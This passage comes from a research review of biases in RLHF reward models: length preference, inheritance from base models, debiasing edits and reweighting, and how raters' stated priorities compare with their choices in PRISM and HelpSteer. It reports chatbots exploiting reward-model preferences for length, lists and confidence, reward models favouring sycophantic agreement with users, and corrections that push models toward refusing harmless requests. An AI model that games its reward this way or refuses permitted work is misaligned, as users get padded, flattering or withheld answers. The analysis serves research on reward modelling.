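The ten leading models differ in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They built one reward model on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and another on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. They first used about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, then between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a separate collection. Every 1,000 training steps, they saved a copy of each model and repeated the search.

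On the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four copies and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. The Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families", and the Gemma-based model did the same for agency words such as "choice". Training on the labels therefore moved both models towards a similar ranking. The labels cannot explain the remaining gap, because they were identical for both models.

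The gap shrank with more pairs, but it took roughly 100,000 to overcome most of it. Even then, a gap remained between each of the two models and a third built on Qwen, a Chinese model family. Two published reward models kept a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs, but their developers had used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's behaviour.

These results may overstate how much reward models inherit from their base models on other subjects. Christian and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, which may have preserved more of the base model's preferences. Preference datasets also probably contain few one-word answers to questions about the greatest thing ever, so the labels had little influence on how the reward models scored such answers. In contrast, every preference pair gives some information about length.

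Changing only the random seed used in pretraining can change which responses a reward model prefers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained the same small language model from scratch five times, each time with a different seed, which determines the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each of these, using the same preference data. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on new pairs from that data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of a reward model's attribute weights may therefore be accidents of pretraining that can't be detected by measuring its accuracy.

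### Early findings on length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced RLHF's tendency to make chatbots' answers longer mainly to the reward models. They trained reward models on three datasets and used each one to train a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. Several research groups had noticed the longer answers by 2023, but most treated them as a side effect of the training algorithm.

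| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | People | Upvotes on a website | Automatic |
| Longer response chosen | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Chatbot's average length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Chatbot's average length after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
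| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

(For RLCD, a language model wrote one response under instructions to be helpful and the other under instructions to be unhelpful, which determined the label.)

These figures do not establish that reward models amplify a mild preference for length in the labels, although later researchers have cited them as evidence of this. A percentage of wins and a correlation are not on the same scale. If a model's score rose by 0.001 for every extra token and depended on nothing else, the correlation would be 1 even though the weight was tiny. A high correlation can mean that the model learned little apart from length. WebGPT is consistent with this explanation. It has the weakest preference for length in its labels but the highest correlation, and its reward model was only about six percentage points more accurate than a rule that always picks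 the longer response.

To calculate the last row of the table, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average score in each band before and after training. On WebGPT, almost all the improvement in reward came from answers getting longer.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting chatbot to the original in 56% to 64% of comparisons, about the same as with the learned reward models (58% to 63%). Any preference the judges had for long answers cannot fully explain this result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT chatbot gave longer text than training on the formula did, yet won only 48% of comparisons. Training on length alone had evidently changed other qualities of the answers too.

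Part of a length preference can also come from whoever supplies the labels. Saito, Wachi and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 judge pairs from hh-rlhf. It usually agreed with the human rater when the rater chose the longer response, but much less often when the rater chose the shorter one. On their measure, where 0 means equal agreement, the gap was 0.33 for GPT-4 and 0.43 for the older GPT-3.5. They concluded that GPT-4 prefers length more than people do. However, a judge with exactly the raters' weights would also show a gap, because verdicts exaggerate a small preference, as the earlier example of a faithful model showed.

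### Fitting the reward model and optimising against it

The emphasis on length can grow when developers fit the reward model, and again when they use reinforcement learning to optimise a chatbot against that model.

Answers can grow much longer during optimisation even if the reward model is faithful, as the earlier example with β showed. Picking high-scoring answers has the same effect. Suppose scores and lengths are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 16 answers to each prompt. The best of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answers are on average 0.5 × 1.77 = 0.88 standard deviations longer than the mean.

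Eisenstein and colleagues observed this kind of growth. In their data on summaries of Reddit posts, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but the model's summaries doubled in length during reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment on hh-rlhf, lists appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning, they appeared in about half of the chatbot's answers for three of the five reward models tested. Those five models differed only in their random seeds, so the increase in lists was probably partly an accident of training. Summaries grew longer with all five reward models, which suggests a shared cause, such as the labels.

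Singhal and colleagues separated the stages by changing one at a time. In the optimisation stage, they tripled the penalty β that keeps a chatbot close to its starting point, which cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120. They also rescaled the rewards, penalised length directly and discarded long outputs. Some of these runs failed to improve the reward, but in every run that did improve it, answers were still longer than before RLHF. The optimisation settings determined how much longer answers became, but the reward model still drove the increase.

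### Balancing the labels

Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from reward models' training data until the longer response won as often as the shorter one at every size of length difference. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. Accuracy also fell on WebGPT, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is barely better than guessing, and on Stack, from 70% to 61.9%. The smaller datasets may explain some of this loss.

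Balancing can also overcorrect. Suppose raters care only about quality, and the longer response wins 60% of the time because it is usually better. To reach 50%, a developer has to discard a third of the pairs that the longer response won. This also removes pairs of equal quality, where each response had won half the time. For every 50 of these pairs won by the shorter response, only 33 won by the longer one remain, so the longer response now wins 40% of them. Among equally good responses, the label weight on length falls from zero to −0.41. A reward model that learned these labels faithfully would penalise length, although no rater disliked it.

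Singhal and colleagues had more success with a different change to the data, adding pairs in which a rejected response to the right question was ranked above a chosen response to another question. Correlations between reward and length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, with no loss of accuracy on any dataset. The added pairs reward relevance, which gives the model something besides length to learn. They may also favour brevity slightly, since rejected responses tend to be shorter.

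### Removing length from a finished model

Since 2023, some reward models have begun to penalise long answers. For *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues used a language model to write three answers to each of a set of school maths questions: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184 and a verbose correct one averaging 477. A model that ignores length should score each correct answer above the incorrect one equally often. An older reward model from OpenAssistant scored the correct answer higher than the incorrect one more often when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to reduce a preference for length, did so less often when it was verbose.

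Fein and colleagues then edited the models' internal states. They averaged the state h over the verbose correct answers, subtracted the average over the concise ones, and scaled the result to a direction p of length 1. Before the model computes a score, the edit removes the part of h that points along p:

new h = h − (p · h) p

If the score is w · h, this edit subtracts (w · p) × (p · h) from it. That is a multiple of p · h, the model's internal measure of verbosity, so the edit works much like ArmoRM's verbosity correction. The edit lowers the scores of long answers if the model rewarded verbosity (w · p is positive) and raises them if the model penalised it.

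The edit reduced the difference in score between concise and verbose answers in both kinds of model. On RewardBench 2, which has much more varied prompts, it cut the older model's correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. For a newer Skywork model that penalised verbosity in the maths test, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. That model's scores already rose with length overall before the edit, which can happen when longer responses are usually better. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

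The same kind of edit did not work for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models favoured agreeing with the user 24% to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with length and four other surface features, and fixed each one at its median value. They compared this with subtracting a fixed penalty per character and with a regression method that estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the estimate.

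The main test was RM-Bench, which contains correct and incorrect answers written in plainer and more elaborate styles. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted in the Easy part, the two answers have the same style in the Normal part, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in the Hard part. The table gives the accuracy of one reward model, FsfairX.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
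|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| Regression on length | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| Fixed neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |

The regression method overcorrected, leaving a model that does better when the correct answer is the plainer one. Shinoda and colleagues present the neuron method as a way to avoid this trade-off, but it changed fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in FsfairX and had almost no effect. In a second reward model, it changed 1.7% of the neurons, and Hard accuracy rose only from 45.7% to 47.6%.

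Shinoda and colleagues also used the corrected reward models to choose training data for chatbots. When they applied the length penalty to the second reward model, a Gemma chatbot's answers became 22% shorter than with the uncorrected model, but the average number of exclamation marks per answer rose from 0.50 to 0.66. The regression method raised it to 0.62. Neither method clearly raised it with FsfairX, so the increase may be specific to the second reward model.

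### When a length penalty changes something else

*Reward Bias Substitution* describes a similar but more serious side effect. The researchers trained a Llama chatbot with 3 billion parameters against a Skywork reward model, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They set λ to 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
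| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have judged the penalty a success. Stated confidence also predicted less reliably whether an answer was correct. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

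According to the paper, the penalty shifts optimisation pressure from length to confidence, which reward models also tend to favour. But confidence could rise without any such preference, because hedges make answers longer and a penalty on length can therefore reduce hedging. Suppose length and hedging are normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. If the total reward has a weight of −0.4 on length and none on hedging, and β is 1, ideal training lowers average length by 0.4 and average hedging by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

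Checks on a fixed set of responses cannot reliably detect such side effects. The researchers proved that a fixed test set can give identical results whether a correction succeeds, shifts the bias to another attribute or makes answers worse, even if the test includes each response's true quality. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and changes only the chatbot's starting behaviour. What a chatbot writes after training depends on what it was likely to write before, and a fixed test set does not contain that information.

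They also retested the regression method on five reward models. When they pooled answers to different prompts, the method cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation became negative for four of the models, and for three of these it was stronger than before the correction. The pooled figure was misleading because only comparisons within a prompt affect which answer wins. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough to rule out that the bias had shifted to another attribute.

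### When the longer response is the right one

In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted the training pairs instead of correcting the scores. For each of about 74,500 Skywork pairs, they estimated how giving the pair more weight would change a reward model's errors on RM-Bench. They then calculated weights that should reduce errors on the Hard part and increase them on the Easy part, and used these weights to retrain a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. About 5% of the pairs received a negative weight, which the researchers implemented by swapping the chosen and rejected responses.

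Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on the Hard part and fell by 14.0 on the Easy part. The largest drops were on harmless requests that a chatbot should answer instead of refusing. Where the full answer to these requests was also the more elaborate response, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to an answer at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% had their labels swapped. When the researchers restored the pairs' weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on the Hard part remained. The longer responses had good reason to win because they answered the question, but a correction aimed at style had treated many of their wins as bias.

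The researchers largely avoided the problem by setting separate targets for chat, code, maths and two kinds of safety request. Accuracy on the elaborate answers to harmless requests then fell by only 1.7 points. However, the gain on the Hard part was smaller, at 10.2 points, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. These tests use RM-Bench's answer key, not raters' own explanations, to determine which response is correct. They show that a length correction can remove a justified preference, but not how often raters have good reasons for their preferences.

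### Tracing a weight to its source

A weight that changes when only the labels change must depend partly on the labels, but it may also depend on the base model. Wang and colleagues applied the pair weights they had calculated for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to other base models. Accuracy on the Hard part rose by 16.0 points in a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 in a larger one, but by only 2.8 in a Llama model. The same labels therefore seem to affect reliance on style differently in different base models, although weights calculated for Gemma would probably suit other Gemma models best.

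A weight that remains after the labels change is harder to interpret. The agency and communion gap remained after training on identical labels, and the language models' probabilities showed the same gap, so the base models are its likely source. There is no similar independent evidence for the source of the length correlation that remained after balancing on RLCD. It could come from the base model, or from qualities of helpful answers, such as detail, that tend to make them longer.

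Removing a weight by editing a finished model provides little evidence of where the weight came from. Fein and colleagues' edit would work equally well on a preference for length that came from raters, GPT-4's labels or pretraining. When a penalty on length makes a chatbot more confident, that is not evidence that raters wanted more confidence, because the penalty doesn't change the choices they made. It does suggest that some of the extra length was useful caution, which a single weight on length cannot distinguish from padding.

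## What raters say they value

A label weight describes what raters chose, which may differ from what they would say they value. When researchers compare the two, people's stated priorities match the kinds of chatbot they prefer but reveal little about which features of the text they reward. Some ratings may not express a settled view.

### Stated weights and weights recovered from decisions

In the *lens model*, which the psychologist Kenneth Hammond applied to clinical judgement in 1955, people cannot observe an object's qualities directly and have to infer them from visible cues. For example, a reader might judge how informative an answer is by its length, its headings and the number of figures it contains.

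*Policy capturing* measures how much each cue affects a person's judgements. A researcher shows someone many cases in which the cues vary, records the person's judgements and regresses them on the cues. The researcher also asks the person how much each cue matters. Suppose a rater divides 100 points between correctness, clarity and length, giving them 70, 20 and 10. If the regression on her ratings gives shares of 40, 20 and 40, she has overstated how much correctness affects her ratings and understated the effect of length. Label weights come from the same kind of regression, usually applied to many people at once.

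The match between the two sets of weights is called *self-insight*. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reviews the psychological research and concludes that people have only partial self-insight, and that the amount depends on how researchers measure it. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have limited access to the causes of their own judgements and often report plausible theories of what should have mattered. Such a report is accurate if the theory is right. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues found that people can give reasons for choices they did not make.

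A mismatch can have causes other than a lack of insight. The person may judge so inconsistently that the regression weights are unreliable, or the researcher may have measured the wrong thing. If a rater says she values informative answers and the researcher counts the figures in each one, a weak link between that count and her ratings may only mean that counting figures is a poor way to measure informativeness.

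### Stated priorities and ratings in PRISM

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* compares stated and recovered weights in the PRISM dataset. PRISM's 1,396 participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how important various attributes of an AI's responses were to them. They then held a median of six conversations each. Up to four chatbots answered the opening prompt of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 of these answers.

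The researchers computed twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven were each meant as a proxy for one attribute in the survey. The other five, which the survey had not asked about, were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and the language of refusals and disclaimers. The researchers then regressed the ratings on all twelve features, with a separate constant for each conversation, chatbot and screen position. The weights are therefore based on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and do not simply reflect a tendency for better chatbots to write longer answers.

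Length had the largest weight. Ratings rose by 5.56 points for each standard deviation of length, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. They fell by 2.14 points for refusal language and hardly changed with cautionary phrases (0.05). For comparison, a participant's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation typically differed by 52 points. The five features missing from the survey improved the regression's fit at least as much as the seven text proxies did. In later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same chatbot, length still had a weight of 1.84 points.

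The weight on length also varied with the request. It was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length. These differences suggest that participants wanted longer answers when the question called for them.

The survey could not show whether participants endorsed a preference for length, because it did not ask. It could show whether people who gave an attribute more priority also rewarded it more. To test this, the researchers let each weight vary with the participant's stated priority:

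rating = constant + (average weight + γ × stated priority) × text proxy + other features

Most participants rated nearly every attribute as important, so the researchers used relative priorities. They subtracted each person's average importance rating from that person's ratings and divided by the person's standard deviation. The coefficient γ is how many more points of weight a participant gives an attribute's text proxy when their stated priority for that attribute is one standard deviation higher. Averaged over the seven attributes, γ was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

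### When other people's perceptions replace text proxies

Most of the proxies were poor measures, so this result is weak evidence that people have little insight into what they reward. After each conversation, participants rated how well their preferred answer did on each attribute. The proxy for factuality, which counts numbers and capitalised words, had almost no link with how factual people found the answer. Cautionary phrases also did not make answers seem safer.

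The researchers therefore built a measure from people's perceptions. For each of the 21 chatbots, they averaged how factual, safe or creative other participants had found its answers. They calculated these averages from half the participants and tested them on the other half. The table gives γ for both measures, estimated in the same regression, with standard errors in brackets.

| Attribute | Average stated importance | Text proxy | γ, text proxy | γ, other people's perceptions |
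|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | 0.40 (0.31) | 1.50 (0.39) |
| Factuality | 88.7 | Numbers and capitalised words | −0.36 (0.28) | 0.71 (0.34) |
| Fluency | 86.8 | Absence of defects such as cut-off endings | −0.20 (0.31) | 1.43 (0.34) |
| Safety | 80.5 | Cautionary phrases | 0.32 (0.17) | 0.88 (0.27) |
| Range of viewpoints | 76.0 | Phrases such as "some people argue" | −0.19 (0.27) | 0.94 (0.28) |
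| Creativity | 69.8 | Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 (0.17) | 0.31 (0.30) |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | Similarity to the participant's self-description | 0.10 (0.20) | 0.17 (0.29) |
| Average | | | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.85 (0.23) |

People who prioritized an attribute more gave higher ratings to chatbots that others found strong on it. A general preference for good chatbots does not explain this. When the researchers paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute, the average γ was −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs in the same kind of regression. The link also remained, though at only 0.29, after they removed each chatbot's overall perceived quality.

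Part of the difference between the two measures may arise because an average over many people is less noisy than a single text feature. A third measure, which combined all twelve text features to best predict people's perceptions, gave an intermediate γ of 0.33. It predicted perceptions only weakly, and the data were too noisy to distinguish its γ clearly from either of the others. The perceptions also come only from answers that participants had preferred, and chatbots that scored well on one attribute usually scored well on the rest.

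The result means that a rater can give factuality high priority, act on that priority, and still have a label weight near zero on a researcher's measure of factuality. A large label weight on a text feature also may not necessarily correspond to anything the rater would name as a priority.

### Longer answers seem more informative

The study's participants perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. The correlations were small, at 0.09 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, when the researchers measured how much longer the preferred answer was than the alternatives, and about 0.15 when they used only the preferred answer's length. Of the twelve features, length still correlated most strongly with both perceptions.

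This makes it hard to decide whether a weight on length is a bias. Suppose a rater cares only about information. Her rating rises by 10 points for each standard deviation of perceived informativeness, and an answer that is one standard deviation longer seems 0.3 standard deviations more informative to her. A regression that includes length but not informativeness would give length a weight of 10 × 0.3 = 3 points.

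If longer answers do contain that much more information, the 3 points reflect only her priority. If their true informativeness rises by only 0.1, 1 point is justified and the other 2 come from mistaking length for content. Adding her rating of informativeness to the regression would reduce the weight on length to zero in both cases, because her rating already includes any such mistake. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would need an independent measure of how much correct and relevant information each answer contains.

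The PRISM study had no such measure, so its 5.56 points could be a justified preference, an error or a mixture of the two.

### Requests for shorter answers

The participants also wrote comments after their conversations, and some complained that answers were too long or too short. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* used rules to detect these comments and found that 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% asked at least once for longer or more detailed ones.

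Participants who asked for shorter answers also tended to give less weight to length in their ratings. For each conversation, the researchers took the share of the participant's other conversations that included a request for shorter answers and subtracted the share that included a request for longer ones. The weight on length fell by 6.16 points for each unit of this net share. If one person asked for shorter answers in one of five other conversations and another asked for longer answers in one of five, their net shares would differ by 0.4, and the first person's weight on length would be about 2.5 points lower, a difference of nearly half the average weight.

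The link remained when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations, so it does not depend on people describing ratings they had already given. It also remained when the regression included the seven relative priorities, which added no detectable information about the weight on length. People therefore seem to have some insight into their taste for length when they talk about length itself, which a survey about broad attributes did not capture.

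The evidence is limited because the rules caught only about a fifth of the requests for shorter or longer answers that an independent reader found, and about a quarter of the comments they flagged were false positives. Requests in a conversation also had no detectable link with the weight on length in that conversation, perhaps because comments often concern its later turns. People can only complain about the answers they receive, so someone who had seen only short answers would have no reason to ask for shorter ones.

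Participants also differed in how much they rewarded length. With ratings converted to standard deviations, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants prefer shorter answers when the other features are equal. But six conversations are too few to identify which participants do. When the researchers estimated each person's feature weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02.

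Knowing what people said barely helped to predict their ratings. A regression with the same weights for everyone ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding stated priorities gave no detectable improvement, and adding the comments raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Replacing the regression with a more flexible model that used no personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

### Written reasons for choices

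In PRISM, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered when they chose their preferred answer, which might be better evidence of what decided a choice than a survey of general priorities. These ratings closely followed how well they thought the answer had performed on the same attribute (an association of 0.55). Once the analysis accounted for those perceptions, the ratings' association with the answer's lead in length was only 0.03. Someone who says "I chose it because it was factual" may be describing her impression accurately without knowing that length helped to create it.

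For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA's annotators explained their choices in written justifications that averaged about 100 words. Wang and colleagues had a language model record which topics each one discussed. Annotators mentioned factors close to the dataset's five attributes, such as being informative, relevant or well written, in 90.1% of the justifications. They mentioned stylistic factors such as being friendly, engaging or persuasive in only 5.9%, and agreement with the user or a match with the user's writing style in 1.4%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidelines directed annotators towards substance.

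The classification overstates the contrast. The 90.1% includes justifications based on an answer being well written (38.0%), concise (19.7%) or well structured (13.5%). *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* treats length and structure as superficial, so by its standards many of these reasons are about style.

The guidelines may have shaped the reasons annotators gave as well as their choices. Annotators who had just read that correctness comes before formatting knew which reasons their employer would accept. Hardly anyone would write that an answer was better because it flattered the user, even if flattery had influenced the choice. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of choices in hh-rlhf, where crowdworkers had looser instructions. NVIDIA's annotators may have resisted this influence, but their failure to mention it is only weak evidence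 of that.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger successor with 40,476 response pairs and more than 6,400 annotators. The annotators' justifications are shorter, usually one or two sentences. The researchers counted how many justifications in each of the two datasets contained keywords linked to each attribute.

| Attribute | HelpSteer2-Preference, language model | HelpSteer2-Preference, first keyword count | HelpSteer2-Preference, second keyword count | HelpSteer3-Preference, keyword count |
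|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% | 11.0% | 39.2% | 16.5% |
| Correctness | 61.4% | 12.9% | 67.7% | 49.4% |
| Coherence | 30.3% | 3.5% | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| Verbosity | 23.6% | 4.0% | 46.5% | 31.2% |
| Complexity | 8.0% | 0.6% | 17.1% | 9.2% |

The two keyword counts for HelpSteer2-Preference differ greatly, although both papers list the same keywords. Either the counting methods differed or one paper contains an error.

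Many of the keyword matches behind the 31.2% for verbosity in HelpSteer3-Preference probably have little to do with length as such. The keywords include "detailed", "comprehensive" and "thorough", which an annotator might use to say that an answer is complete, and the guidelines rewarded completeness. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second keyword count for verbosity is almost twice the language model's figure, so keyword matching probably overstates verbosity. The 31.2% therefore may not conflict with the guidelines, which say that verbosity should usually have no direct effect on the ranking and that annotators should slightly prefer the shorter answer in a tie. The figure also combines praise for brevity with praise for detail, so it does not show which way length influenced the choices.

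The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines include a worked example in which the longer of two correct answers about photosynthesis is preferred for its style, formatting and additional facts. An annotator who followed this example would choose a longer answer and give its content as a reason, but a regression on the choices could still produce a positive weight on length.

An experiment could test how completely annotators' stated reasons explain their choices. Researchers could show a random half of the annotators a longer version of one answer that adds no information. If those annotators chose the answer more often than the others did, but didn't mention its length more often, length would have influenced their choices without appearing in their reasons.

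### Ratings without a settled opinion

All these comparisons assume that raters have preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on research into *non-attitudes*, the answers people give to survey questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated.

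Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference partly reflects what a person cares about, but different wording might change the answer. They propose testing whether raters give the same answer when they see an item again, when it is reworded without changing its meaning, and when the responses appear in a different order.

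They applied the first test to PRISM. Of 683 pairs of ratings that the same person gave to very similar items, 136 (19.9%) differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In a robustness check in the same paper, the rate was much higher, at 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. But most of those pairs may be different answers to the same prompt, which people should rate differently. PRISM's opening turns alone contain about 41,000 such pairs. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the smaller set involved identical answers, so that count also includes some different answers.

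In the strictest comparison, there were 44 cases in which the same participant gave different ratings to the same answer from the same chatbot to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues classified them by hand as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four apparent mistakes and one real but unsettled opinion. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another was asking whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, and rated a neutral answer that could be seen as balanced or evasive at 87 and then 54.

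The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 cases, but all 44 were selected for being inconsistent, so this figure doesn't estimate how common non-attitudes are in general. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of which topics people could plausibly have preferences about. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but some of these may have a simpler explanation. PRISM participants saw up to four answers side by side, so someone who ranked greetings consistently might still rate the same one 100 next to poor alternatives and 50 next to good ones.

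The researchers tested the effect of wording using PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made what the researchers judged to be the same request in different words. A person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 15 points in 29% of 281 comparisons, and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The average rating for the reactor prompts also fell from 79.6 to 64.7 between the two wordings, so the wording shifted people's ratings in a common direction. The averages for the other two pairs hardly changed.

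The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. However, they measure inconsistency here by how much a person's ratings vary within a topic, relative to across randomly chosen prompts, so someone who carefully distinguishes mild from severe requests on the same topic would also count as inconsistent. They leave open whether excluding inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

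The effect on label weights depends on what people do when they have no settled view. Random answers can hide a priority but not create one, because they shrink the weights, as erratic rating always does. For example, if a fifth of all choices became coin tosses, a label weight of 0.41 on length would fall to 0.32.

Raters' default choice when they can't decide can put a label weight on an attribute they don't value. If raters with no preference for length can't decide in a fifth of pairs, and pick the longer answer in three-quarters of those, the label weight on length is 0.20, the same as for a mild but sincere preference.

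These problems are probably less severe for direct comparisons of answers than for abstract questions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially those between answers that clearly differ in quality, reflect stable preferences. They worry more about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where people may never have considered the question before.

They recommend that developers repeat 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. A 5% repeat rate would add $250 to the $5,000 cost of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each. Repeats would expose raters who answer at random, but not a rater who picks the longer answer whenever she is unsure, because she would make the same choice each time. An option to answer "no preference" might expose her, if raters are willing to use it.
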